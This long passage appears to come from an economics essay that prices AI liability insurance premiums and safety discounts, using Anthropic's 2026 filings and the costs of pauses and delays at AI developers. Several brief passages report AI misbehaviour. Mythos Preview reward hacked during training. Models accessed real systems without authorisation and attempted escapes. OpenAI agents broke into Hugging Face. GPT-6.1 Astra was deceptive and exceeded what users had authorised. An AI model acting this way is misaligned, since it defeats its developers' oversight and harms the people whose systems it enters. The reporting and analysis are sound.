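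These audits mostly concern businesses that use AI. Like other simulated tests, they reveal little about rare disasters. An accident with a 4% chance of happening in a year of use by millions of people might never appear in 10,000 test conversations. A frontier developer could pass such an audit and still pose most of the risk that the $2 billion policy is meant to cover.

None of these companies appears to publish a standard discount for passing an audit or earning a certificate. They may well offer discounts privately, but a developer deciding whether to pay for a safety measure needs to know the saving in advance. The post for the Institute for Law & AI itself leaves open whether outside verification will become a box-ticking exercise.

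### The $40 million discount

With no published discount to copy, the running example uses an assumed one of 20%, or $40 million off the $200 million premium. The figure follows from the parts of the premium:

*discount as a share of the premium = (expected loss ÷ premium) × fall in risk × share of the saving that the insurer passes on*

With the running example's expected loss of $80 million, the discount is 40% × 50% × 100%, or 20%. The 40% is the loss ratio, at the bottom of Trout's usual target range. At 60%, the top of the range, the same measure would earn a 30% discount.

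The assumption that the insurer passes on its full saving is generous. An insurer will offer a smaller discount if it doubts that the measure works or that the developer will keep it up, or if the developer can't easily switch to another insurer.

| Assumed discount | Value each year | Premium after the discount | One way it could come about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 million | $180 million | The measure halves the risk, and the insurer passes on half of its saving |
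| 20% | $40 million | $160 million | The measure halves the risk, and the insurer passes on all of its saving |
| 50% | $100 million | $100 million | The measure halves the risk, and the insurer also takes $60 million off its charges for uncertainty and capital |

A 50% discount is hard to justify because it is worth $100 million, more than the insurer's entire expected loss. Even if a measure removed all risk of a claim, the reduction in expected claims would be smaller than the discount, so the insurer would also have to reduce other parts of the premium.

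The $30 million margin for uncertainty is the most likely of these to fall. If regular inspections convinced the insurer that its estimate of the risk was accurate, it could drop the margin entirely, and the discount would rise from $40 million to $70 million, or 35%. Inspections could therefore lower the premium without making the model any safer.

The $70 million cost of capital would be harder to reduce. Halving the chance of this accident from 4% to 2% leaves it well above the European capital standard's threshold of 0.5% a year. The insurer would still have to be ready to pay the full $2 billion, so it might not be able to release much capital.

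The discount would be far smaller on the insurance that developers can buy now. By the estimate above, OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover would cost between $150,000 and $30 million a year, so a 20% discount would save OpenAI between $30,000 and $6 million a year.

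## Comparing the premium with revenue, compute spending and valuation

Anthropic took in about $17 billion between July and September 2026. At that pace, the $200 million premium would cost it about 29 cents per $100 of revenue, and the $40 million safety discount would save it about six cents. Amounts this small relative to revenue seem unlikely to change what a company does, but percentages of revenue are only a rough guide, and even a small discount can exceed the cost of a cheap safety measure.

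### Anthropic's finances

Anthropic is the easiest frontier developer to examine because it had to publish accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its prospectus of October 26 left its third-quarter results and contractual obligations blank. An amendment on November 2 supplied most of the missing numbers, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.96 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Much of this pays for compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run its models. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) puts compute and infrastructure costs at $9.86 billion for the third quarter, or 58 cents per dollar of revenue. For the first nine months, Anthropic reported a $14.4 billion (329%) increase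 in these costs, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion, more than half of it in the third quarter.

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of compute bought on short-term contracts and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

The $104 billion net loss Anthropic reported for the nine months is much less useful. About $94.3 billion of it came from changes in the value of financing agreements, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Most of these were convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rose, which increased the loss the company recorded.

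Anthropic has promised to spend far more in future. At the end of September, its commitments came to $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and it expected to pay $69.8 billion of that within a year. About $213.8 billion of the total is less certain, because it depends on conditions such as a supplier's ability to raise money, or because the contract can be terminated. The total leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount, according to The National Law Review.

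The share sale closed on November 20, when Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. The company itself received about $91.6 billion, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). It raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) puts its cash after the sale at about $230 billion, not counting proceeds from the last 147 million shares. The banks that handled the sale shared $550 million in fees, nearly three times the yearly premium in the running example.

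### The premium and the discount as percentages

The table shows the $200 million premium and the $40 million discount as percentages of each of these amounts. Quarterly figures are multiplied by four because premiums are yearly. The percentages are calculated from the premium and discount assumed in the earlier sections.

| Compared with | Amount | $200 million premium | $40 million discount |
|---|---|---|---|
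| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter × 4 | $67.8 billion | 0.29% | 0.06% |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of October | $81 billion | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| Its compute and infrastructure expense, third quarter × 4 | $39.5 billion | 0.51% | 0.10% |
| Its payments due on commitments in the year to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | 0.29% | 0.06% |
| Its adjusted operating profit, third quarter × 4 | about $10 billion | 2% | 0.4% |
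| Its operating loss, third quarter × 4 | $2.3 billion | 9% | 2% |
| Its operating profit, second and third quarters combined × 2 | $0.8 billion | 25% | 5% |
| Its cash after the share sale | about $230 billion | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Its market value on December 3 | $1.63 trillion | 0.012% | 0.002% |
| OpenAI's reported valuation (unaudited) | $1.25 trillion | 0.016% | 0.003% |

The October revenue figure comes from Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* (2026). It was $10 billion higher than a month earlier, so the percentages of revenue are probably falling quickly. An insurer would have had to raise its premium by about 14% in October to keep it at the same share of Anthropic's revenue.

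OpenAI has delayed its own share sale, and its valuation is uncertain. Nairametrics says OpenAI secured $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) calls the $1.25 trillion a reduced target. If OpenAI did receive the $11 billion, that money could pay the premium for 55 years.

Google, the other developer in this group, belongs to a large listed company and is one of Anthropic's biggest shareholders, with a stake that Mint puts at around 13%. At Anthropic's market value in early December, that stake alone was worth roughly $200 billion, about a thousand times the premium.

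Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX under two agreements that will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all of it. At that price, $200 million buys just under two days of computing and $40 million buys about nine hours. When SpaceX described the arrangement in June, the price was $1.25 billion a month, according to a comparison of the two companies' filings in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The same $200 million would then have paid for nearly five days.

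### What the comparisons can show

Anthropic could clearly afford the $200 million premium out of its revenue. It could recover the whole amount by raising its prices about 0.3%, provided that customers didn't leave. A law requiring the $2 billion policy would be unlikely to put Anthropic out of business, but a company that can pass on a cost so easily has little reason to change its behaviour to avoid it.

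Anthropic already pays extra for short-term compute when demand is high. It told investors that the $5 billion of such compute it bought in the third quarter cost significantly more than similar compute under its multi-year contracts. Assuming the difference was only 10%, Anthropic paid about $455 million extra in three months, more than twice the yearly insurance premium. A company willing to pay that much extra to serve customers is unlikely to turn many of them away for a $40 million discount on its premium.

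The same premium can look much larger when compared with operating profit. Anthropic's operating profit for the second and third quarters combined was $407 million, and a $100 million premium for those six months would have taken a quarter of it. Anthropic also reports an adjusted operating profit, which leaves out certain costs. On that measure, the third-quarter margin was 15% of revenue, and the premium would take only 2% of the profit. Both percentages are correct, but the 25% is so high mainly because the operating profit was close to zero.

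The three-month discount of $10 million could still affect a decision in a quarter when a manager hopes to turn a small operating loss into a small profit. But in Anthropic's third quarter, it would have reduced the loss by less than 2%.

A company with enough cash doesn't need much insurance. Anthropic's $230 billion in cash is 46 times the $5 billion award in the running example, and the $2 billion policy would protect it from a loss equal to less than 1% of that cash. Companies often pay more than the expected payout to avoid a loss they would struggle to bear, but Anthropic could bear a $2 billion loss.

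Not all of Anthropic's cash is spare, however, because it has $69.8 billion of commitments to meet by September 2027. Mint reports that Goldman Sachs analysts don't expect the company to have a year of positive free cash flow until 2030. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, emphasises how little it has spent. By June it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Both views can be right, because most of the payments Anthropic has promised come later. A $5 billion award would be easier to pay in 2026 than in a year when Anthropic had used up its cash and investors had lost interest.

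Valuation gives a sense of how much is at stake when a developer decides what to release. But a company's market value reflects all the future profits investors expect it to make, while the premium is for a single year. If investors want a 10% annual return, paying $200 million every year forever is equivalent to paying $2 billion today. That is about 0.12% of Anthropic's market value, ten times the percentage in the table but still very small. A permanent $40 million discount would be worth $400 million, or about 0.025%.

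Changes that small would be indistinguishable from ordinary movements in the share price. On December 3, a 9.3% rise put Anthropic on track to add about $140 billion to its market value, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. Eight days earlier, the shares had traded at $73.85, about 40% below their December price. News reports also differ on the company's total market value. The Irish Times gives $1.3 trillion at a price of about $97 a share, while WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) gives around $1.5 trillion at $83, probably because they count different sets of shares.

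A high valuation can give a developer reasons to hurry or to be careful. If releasing a model early raised Anthropic's market value by 1%, shareholders would gain about $16 billion, which no plausible discount could match. But a serious accident could also frighten investors. If it cut the market value by 5%, or about $82 billion, a safety measure that lowered the yearly chance of the accident from 4% to 2% would save shareholders an expected $1.6 billion a year, about 40 times the discount. Nobody knows how investors would react to such an accident, and managers who think it very unlikely would value preventing it much less. Still, for a developer worth over a trillion dollars, both incentives may be far stronger than anything an insurer could offer on a $2 billion policy.

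### Smaller developers

The same premium would be much harder for a smaller company to pay, and Anthropic was recently such a company. In the second quarter of 2025, it had revenue of $787 million and an operating loss of $1.2 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). At that pace, a $200 million annual premium would have taken 6.4% of its revenue, more than 20 times the share it would take now, and the $40 million discount would have been worth 1.3%. According to WGCU, the founders quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars after leaving OpenAI, and one year's premium could have used up much of that.

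An insurer might charge a smaller developer less. If it set premiums by revenue, as many cyber insurers do, it might have charged Anthropic about $9 million a year in mid-2025, which was 0.29% of its revenue then, the same share as $200 million is today. But a 20% discount would have been worth less than $2 million, compared with $40 million on a $200 million premium. Some safety tests probably cost about as much to run on a small developer's model as on a large one's, so the smaller discount would pay for far fewer of them. A premium that small developers can afford may therefore make the discount too small to pay for much safety work.

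This is awkward because small developers may be the ones whose incentives most need correcting. With insurance, the first section's developer with only $1 billion to lose would pay three times as much for the safety measure, but its annual premium would equal a fifth of everything it had. Trout's proposed $2 billion mandate avoids much of this problem by applying only to the leading developers, but it gives up the extra caution that insurance might have produced in a small company with a dangerous model.

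### Why a small percentage can still matter

Leaving aside a safety measure's other benefits, a company should adopt it if the premium discount it earns exceeds its cost. None of the percentages in the table affects that comparison. A company with $68 billion of revenue should pay $30 million for a measure that earns a $40 million discount, because it comes out $10 million ahead. A company with $500 million of revenue should not pay $60 million for the same discount, even though $40 million is 8% of its revenue.

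A developer's size matters when the cost of a measure grows with the business. For example, a filter that checks every answer a model gives uses more computing power as more people use the model, so it is useful to compare the discount with compute spending. At Anthropic's third-quarter spending level, the $40 million discount would pay for a filter that raised the company's compute and infrastructure expense by 0.1%, but not one that raised it by 1%.

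The effect of a saving also depends on who inside the company gets it. Assuming a safety researcher costs $1 million a year, $40 million would pay for 40 of them for a year, equal to less than 1% of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at the end of September. The chief executive of a company that spends over $100 million a day on compute might never discuss such a sum, but the head of a testing team might work hard to earn it if the team could keep the money.

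As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic also has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct materially affects and with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. It might therefore adopt some safety measures that lose money even without a premium discount, and a discount for those measures would add no safety. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic is willing to sacrifice for safety. If he is right, investors may expect Anthropic to watch costs more closely than it does.

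The discount would be far too small, for example, to persuade Anthropic to stop serving customers that violate its usage policy. The company estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from such customers, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, while the discount for nine months would be $30 million. If an insurer required Anthropic to stop serving all of these customers to get the discount, the lost revenue would be at least 55 times the discount, although Anthropic would also save the cost of serving them.

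## Pricing the safety decisions the discount would have to change

Few safety measures would cost a developer as much as turning away 5% of its revenue. An audit, an extra external evaluation, a few more monitoring staff or a security upgrade may cost only a few million dollars. Delaying a release, pausing training or withholding a finished model can cost hundreds of millions. The $40 million safety discount is between these amounts, so it could plausibly pay for some measures but not others.

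The developer in the running example earns the $40 million discount by halving its yearly chance of a $5 billion award. A measure that cut the chance by a twentieth would save the insurer $4 million in expected claims, so the discount would be about that much. An audit that cost $5 million and prevented one accident in 20 wouldn't pay for itself through the premium alone.

The discount also makes no difference if the developer would have taken the measure without it. Without a discount, the solvent, insured developer in the first section would pay up to $60 million to halve its risk, and with one it would pay up to $100 million, so the discount would change its decision only if the measure cost between those amounts. For the overconfident developer, the range is $15 million to $55 million.

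### Measures that cost tens of millions or less

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly gave the size of their safety work in days, people and computing power, so converting these figures to dollars requires some assumptions.

In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model. The company was using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, and saw signs that the model was finding ways to earn rewards without doing the work. It went back to an earlier version and changed the tasks, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $49 million a day (The Indian Express, 2026). If this training run used 10% of that daily spending, repeating three days cost about $15 million.

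More monitoring staff might cost a similar amount. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which software alerts the safety, security and research teams when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the model's activity. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes about five employees, so covering all three teams would take about 15. At the $1 million per employee assumed in the previous section, that is about $15 million a year. The true figure is probably lower because people on call can do other work between alerts.

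The software also needs computing power, which can cost far more than the staff. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the monitored inference (running a model, as opposed to training it), although the percentage varies widely between tasks. At 20%, $40 million would pay to monitor $200 million of inference a year. That much inference equals only 0.5% of Anthropic's annualised compute and infrastructure expense, and monitoring ten times as much would cost $400 million.

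An outside evaluation team might cost $5 million a year, the figure assumed earlier for an insurer's own evaluators. But the expense may matter less to developers than the risk of exposing trade secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks they have not fully kept this promise, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. An insurer that asked for the same access would face the same objection.

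| Measure | Size | Assumption used to price it | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation team | Not published | $5 million a year | $5 million a year |
| Discarding flawed training | Three days | The run uses 10% of compute | $15 million once |
| Answering alerts at all hours | Three teams | 15 people at $1 million each | $15 million a year |
| Automated monitoring | 20% of the inference monitored | $200 million of inference monitored | $40 million a year |

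### Measures the developer would take anyway

Illinois SB 315 requires annual audits of frontier developers, so a covered developer has to pay for an audit whether or not its insurer offers a discount. If the insurer takes $4 million off the premium because the developer passed its audit, the developer saves $4 million for obeying the law, and the discount makes its models no safer. The discount could still pay for something the law doesn't require, such as a second audit in the same year, and only that extra work should count as an effect of insurance.

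New laws could remove more measures from the list. In an essay published on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If Congress adopted these proposals, a discount for any of them would mostly reward developers for obeying the law.

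Customers can have the same effect as a law if they refuse to buy without a particular security certificate. More than 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $1 million in the year to September 2026, according to The Indian Express. If 40 of them refused to buy from a developer that lacked the certificate, it would risk losing at least $40 million of revenue a year, which might be enough to make it get one.

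A company's own policies are harder to classify. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's own set of rules about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that its Astra model had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. A discount for those safeguards would seem to add nothing while the framework already requires them, but OpenAI can change its rules, and it said in August that it would revise the framework. A discount might make a company less willing to weaken such a rule, although this would be very hard to detect because the rule would just stay the same.

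Some safety measures also make the product better. Mythos Preview had been writing notes to a reviewer who didn't exist and filling its answers with disclaimers before Anthropic discarded the three days of training. Customers would have found this annoying, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to fix it.

Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead over competitors to follow its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts it, but says that at other times it doesn't, or has little choice. An insurer couldn't easily tell which measures Anthropic would have taken without a discount.

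### What a delay costs

Delays are harder to price because much of the cost never appears on a bill. The developer keeps paying for chips and staff that have less to do, and the profit from its new model arrives later than planned. A simple estimate is:

*cost of delay = days of delay × (idle compute per day + idle staff per day + profit the new model would have added per day)*

Anthropic spent about $107 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and received about $184 million a day in revenue, according to its accounts. The three cases below use rounded figures of $100 million and $180 million. In all three, half of any extra revenue goes to serving the customers who bring it in, each idle employee costs $1 million a year, and each day of delay in training delays the release by a day. The other assumptions differ from case to case.

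| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute left idle | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Staff left idle | None | 500 | 1,000 |
| Extra revenue from the new model | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Cost per day | $2.9 million | $15.9 million | $50.7 million |
| Cost of two weeks | $41 million | $222 million | $710 million |
| Cost of three months (91 days) | $264 million | $1.4 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Length of delay that $40 million would cover | 14 days | 2.5 days | 19 hours |

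In the middle case, a two-week delay costs $140 million in idle compute, $19 million in idle staff and $63 million in lost profit. A three-month delay costs $910 million, $125 million and $410 million respectively. The $40 million discount falls slightly short of covering even a two-week delay that disrupts very little.

Idle compute is the largest and most doubtful item in the middle case. Anthropic has promised to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined minimum of $269.4 billion, largely regardless of how much of their capacity it uses, so pausing training wouldn't reduce its bill by much. But Anthropic might be able to use the spare chips to serve customers. If those chips could replace some of the short-term compute it bought in the third quarter, the idle compute would cost nothing, and the two-week delay would cost about $82 million, which is still twice the discount.

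Lost profit depends on how much better the new model is than the one customers already have. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% from the second quarter to the third, which Mowshowitz considers slow for the company. The high case assumes that a single new model accounts for a little under half of such a rise. A better model could increase revenue quickly, because about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage.

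The three-month figures are less reliable than the two-week ones. Over three months, a company has time to find other work for its staff and chips, which would lower the cost. It could also permanently lose customers to competitors, a loss the formula leaves out.

Anthropic has already held back a model for longer than three months. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, reports that Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of the year. If an earlier release would have raised that by 5%, and half of the increase was profit, the 120-day delay cost about $270 million, or nearly seven years of the discount.

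### Five decisions from 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026, and they published enough about five of these decisions to allow rough estimates of what each one cost. The estimates use the daily costs above unless stated otherwise. For OpenAI, this means assuming its costs and revenue are similar to Anthropic's.

**Anthropic's pause of higher-risk training.** In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident in August. In response, Anthropic paused training for several weeks in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. During the pause, it built software to detect and block models' escape attempts. By the end of August, it had resumed most of this training.

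If the pause lasted four weeks and left 1% to 2% of Anthropic's compute idle, it cost between $28 million and $56 million. This estimate leaves out lost profit because there is little sign that the pause delayed products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, for example. If the company moved the spare compute to other training, even $28 million is too high.

In early April, Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described the transfer alongside the company's response to the summer's incidents, but the transfer had begun earlier. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs. Anthropic's reasons included that Mythos was now valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that the company's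 own use of AI agents had outgrown its security.

At $1 million a year each, 150 engineers cost $37.5 million for three months, almost exactly the value of the discount. The product teams also stopped developing most new features. Mowshowitz's growth figure implies revenue of about $11.6 billion in the second quarter. If those features would have added 1% to that revenue, and half of the added revenue would have been profit, the delay cost another $58 million, for a total of about $96 million.

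Anthropic moved more people later in the year. Mathur reports that it had reassigned dozens of technical staff by November 30 and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders. At the same assumed $1 million per person, 100 people would cost $100 million a year, two and a half times the discount.

For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The main reasons it gave were that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and that early evidence suggested Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't publish a figure.

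Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued, so the high case seems unlikely. The low and middle cases give a cost of $41 million to $222 million. This range doesn't include OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it didn't restart until August 28, ten days after it announced the pause.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything involving safety and alignment requires a trade-off.

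OpenAI did not lose everything it had spent on the model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company will keep refining it and may use the work in later versions. Customers could also use GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in September, so the lost profit depends only on how much more they would have paid for the newer model. That could still be a lot. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company expected GPT-6.1 to be much better at working without human help. Withholding GPT-6.1 for three months would cost $82 million if it would have added 1% to revenue, and $410 million if it would have added 5%. The discount would cover 44 days in the first case and nine days in the second.

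**Anthropic's delayed training run.** Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for a new frontier model by more than a month. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* says the delay was for stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

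In his November essay, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve both security and alignment. Tech Trenches argues that the company first described this delay to investors as a risk and later to the public as leadership on safety. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks very substantial because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

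At the low and middle daily costs, a six-week pause costs between $122 million and $667 million. The actual cost may be closer to the lower end, because UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and made up for part of the delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and planned to spend the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay would have cost almost nothing.

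Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought the six-week delay would cost. Tech Trenches points out that the stock joined a set of major indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

| Decision | Main reasons given | Estimated cost | $40 million as a share of the cost |
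|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training for several weeks | Models accessed real systems during tests | $28 million–$56 million | 71%–143% |
| Anthropic moves about 150 engineers | Security had not kept up with AI capabilities and use | $38 million–$96 million | 42%–107% |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Hugging Face break-in and Astra's cyber capabilities | $41 million–$222 million | 18%–98% |
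| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra (first three months) | Deception and unauthorised actions | $82 million–$410 million | 10%–49% |
| Anthropic delays pretraining by six weeks | Protection of weights and better alignment | $122 million–$667 million | 6%–33% |

The ranges are wide because the companies haven't said how much compute each decision left idle or how much revenue it cost them. The ranking of the decisions by cost is more reliable than the amounts. Moving people and pausing part of a training programme cost less than holding back a whole model, mainly because the company can keep selling and improving its other products.

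### What the discount could have changed

OpenAI's two statements about its pause and Astra don't mention insurance, and neither does Anthropic's account of its own pauses and transfers. Jain's reported reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 and Amodei's stated reasons for delaying pretraining don't include it either. This is only weak evidence that insurers had no influence, since a company might prefer not to disclose a complaint from its insurer. But the money at stake was probably small. By the earlier estimate, a 20% discount on OpenAI's reported cover would be worth at most $6 million a year, which would pay for about nine hours of delay in the middle case.

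The companies had other reasons to be careful. Fortune (2026) wrote in September that both were reportedly preparing to sell shares at trillion-dollar valuations, and that they seemed to be competing to look more concerned about safety. Since they made all five decisions without any known discount, a $40 million discount would have rewarded them for what they did anyway.

The discount might have led OpenAI and Anthropic to do a little more. In the middle case, it would have covered the cost of extending OpenAI's two-week pause by two and a half days, or of keeping 150 Anthropic engineers on security work for about three more months, excluding the cost of delaying new features. These extensions would be worthwhile only if they reduced risk enough to earn the full discount, and it seems very optimistic to expect a few more days of security work to halve the risk of a $5 billion accident.

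A developer usually bears the cost of a pause once, but an insurer could give it a discount for several years for the safeguards built during the pause. Five years of the $40 million discount would total $200 million, close to the middle estimate of what a two-week pause would cost. But the developer couldn't count on the discount continuing when deciding whether to pause, because the insurer might lower its estimate of the safeguards' value as models changed.

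The insurer would also have to check that the delay was real. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its pretraining run or will see the day it starts. If an insurer paid for each week of delay, a developer could plan an early start date and then postpone it. Paying for tested safeguards would avoid this problem, and the developer could decide whether it needed a pause to build them.

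The discount is more likely to change small commitments that a developer repeats with each model. In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026) considers this absurdly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If this capabilities research costs $30 million a day and the new model would make it 5% more productive, the wait costs $1.5 million a day, or $21 million per model. A $40 million discount would then pay for another 26 days. The insurer would need access to the company's research to enforce the rule, because the wait doesn't apply to safety research and Anthropic decides which projects count as safety.

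## Allowing for competition between developers

The delays priced so far cost developers idle chips, idle staff and late profit. If a competitor uses the time to take the lead, a delay could cost far more. Suppose the first developer to reach some level of AI wins a prize worth *V*, and a safety measure lowers a developer's chance of winning by *d*. On average, the measure costs that developer:

*value of the lost chance = d × V*

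Investors valued Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion in late 2026. If *V* is that amount, a measure that lowers Anthropic's chance of winning by one percentage point costs it $15 billion, or 375 years of the $40 million safety discount. One year's discount offsets a fall of only about 0.003 percentage points, or one chance in 37,500. Waiving the whole $200 million premium would offset only 0.013 points.

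This comparison slightly understates the discount's value, because the developer gets the discount every year and loses the prize only once. Treated as a permanent saving, the discount is worth about $400 million today and offsets 0.027 points.

By the same arithmetic, if each week of delay lowered the developer's chance by 0.1 percentage points, a week would cost $1.5 billion and the discount would pay for about four and a half hours of delay. In the middle case, the discount paid for two and a half days when the only costs counted were idle resources and late profit.

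### What the prize calculation assumes

The calculation assumes one large prize. Anthropic encourages this view by writing in its prospectus that AI could have "potentially decisive influence" over many human activities, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", meaning to use AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. If the first company to close the loop pulled away from everyone else, a few weeks could matter enormously.

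So far, though, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has had the best model for long, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The article also cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. Developers seem to be competing for a series of small prizes rather than a single large one. A slow developer would still lose revenue, though, since Anthropic earned more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue from models less than six months old.

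A company's market value is also a poor measure of *V*, because investors have already averaged over the futures in which it wins and loses. If they gave Anthropic a 30% chance of the prize and expected the company to be worthless otherwise, a market value of $1.5 trillion would imply a prize of $5 trillion. The discount would then offset less than 0.001 points. If only a tenth of the market value depended on finishing first, *V* would be $150 billion and the discount would still offset only 0.027 points.

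The value of *d* is harder to defend than the value of *V*. Nobody has measured how much a week's delay changes a developer's chance of winning, and many safety measures may not change that chance at all.

Finally, the people in charge have to believe that the prize is real and that they would lose speed. Trout argues that it barely matters whether they are right. Several have described advanced AI in existential terms, and he thinks we should assume they sincerely believe that winning the race means deciding humanity's future. A chief executive who believes this may value winning at more than any market price. But one who also believes that winning carelessly would lead to catastrophe has a reason to slow down that the formula leaves out.

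### Evidence of a race

Trout's evidence comes mostly from early 2025. Investors then valued OpenAI at about 75 times its last annual revenue, Anthropic at about 30 times, and xAI at about 800 times. OpenAI had spent an estimated $5 billion or more on research and development in 2024, roughly 150% of its revenue. These figures show that investors expected a huge market, but they are weaker evidence of a winner-takes-all contest, since investors were paying high prices for several competitors at once.

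Trout also argues that the race has drawn developers' attention away from the rarest and worst risks. He cites reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on the control of future superhuman AI. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to get more priority. This evidence is consistent with a race, but overconfidence could also explain much of it.

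Trout also imagines a law that makes OpenAI and xAI hold $20 billion in cash at all times in case of a major accident. His gut feeling is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run the two companies, wouldn't behave much differently, even if the sum were $80 billion. He concludes that limited assets are not the main problem with developers' incentives.

That suggests a $200 million premium would be too small to change what a developer does. A company that holds $20 billion still owns the money, but it gives up what it could have earned elsewhere. If investors want 10% and cash earns 4%, holding $20 billion costs $1.2 billion a year, six times the premium, and holding $80 billion costs $4.8 billion. If costs this large wouldn't change what a chief executive does, a smaller one probably wouldn't either.

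But the cash required in the thought experiment is the same however the company behaves. It makes the company more able to pay damages but doesn't reward any particular safety measure. A chief executive whose decisions were unaffected by the requirement could still accept a $40 million discount for a measure that costs $10 million. The thought experiment is therefore better evidence about flat premiums than about discounts.

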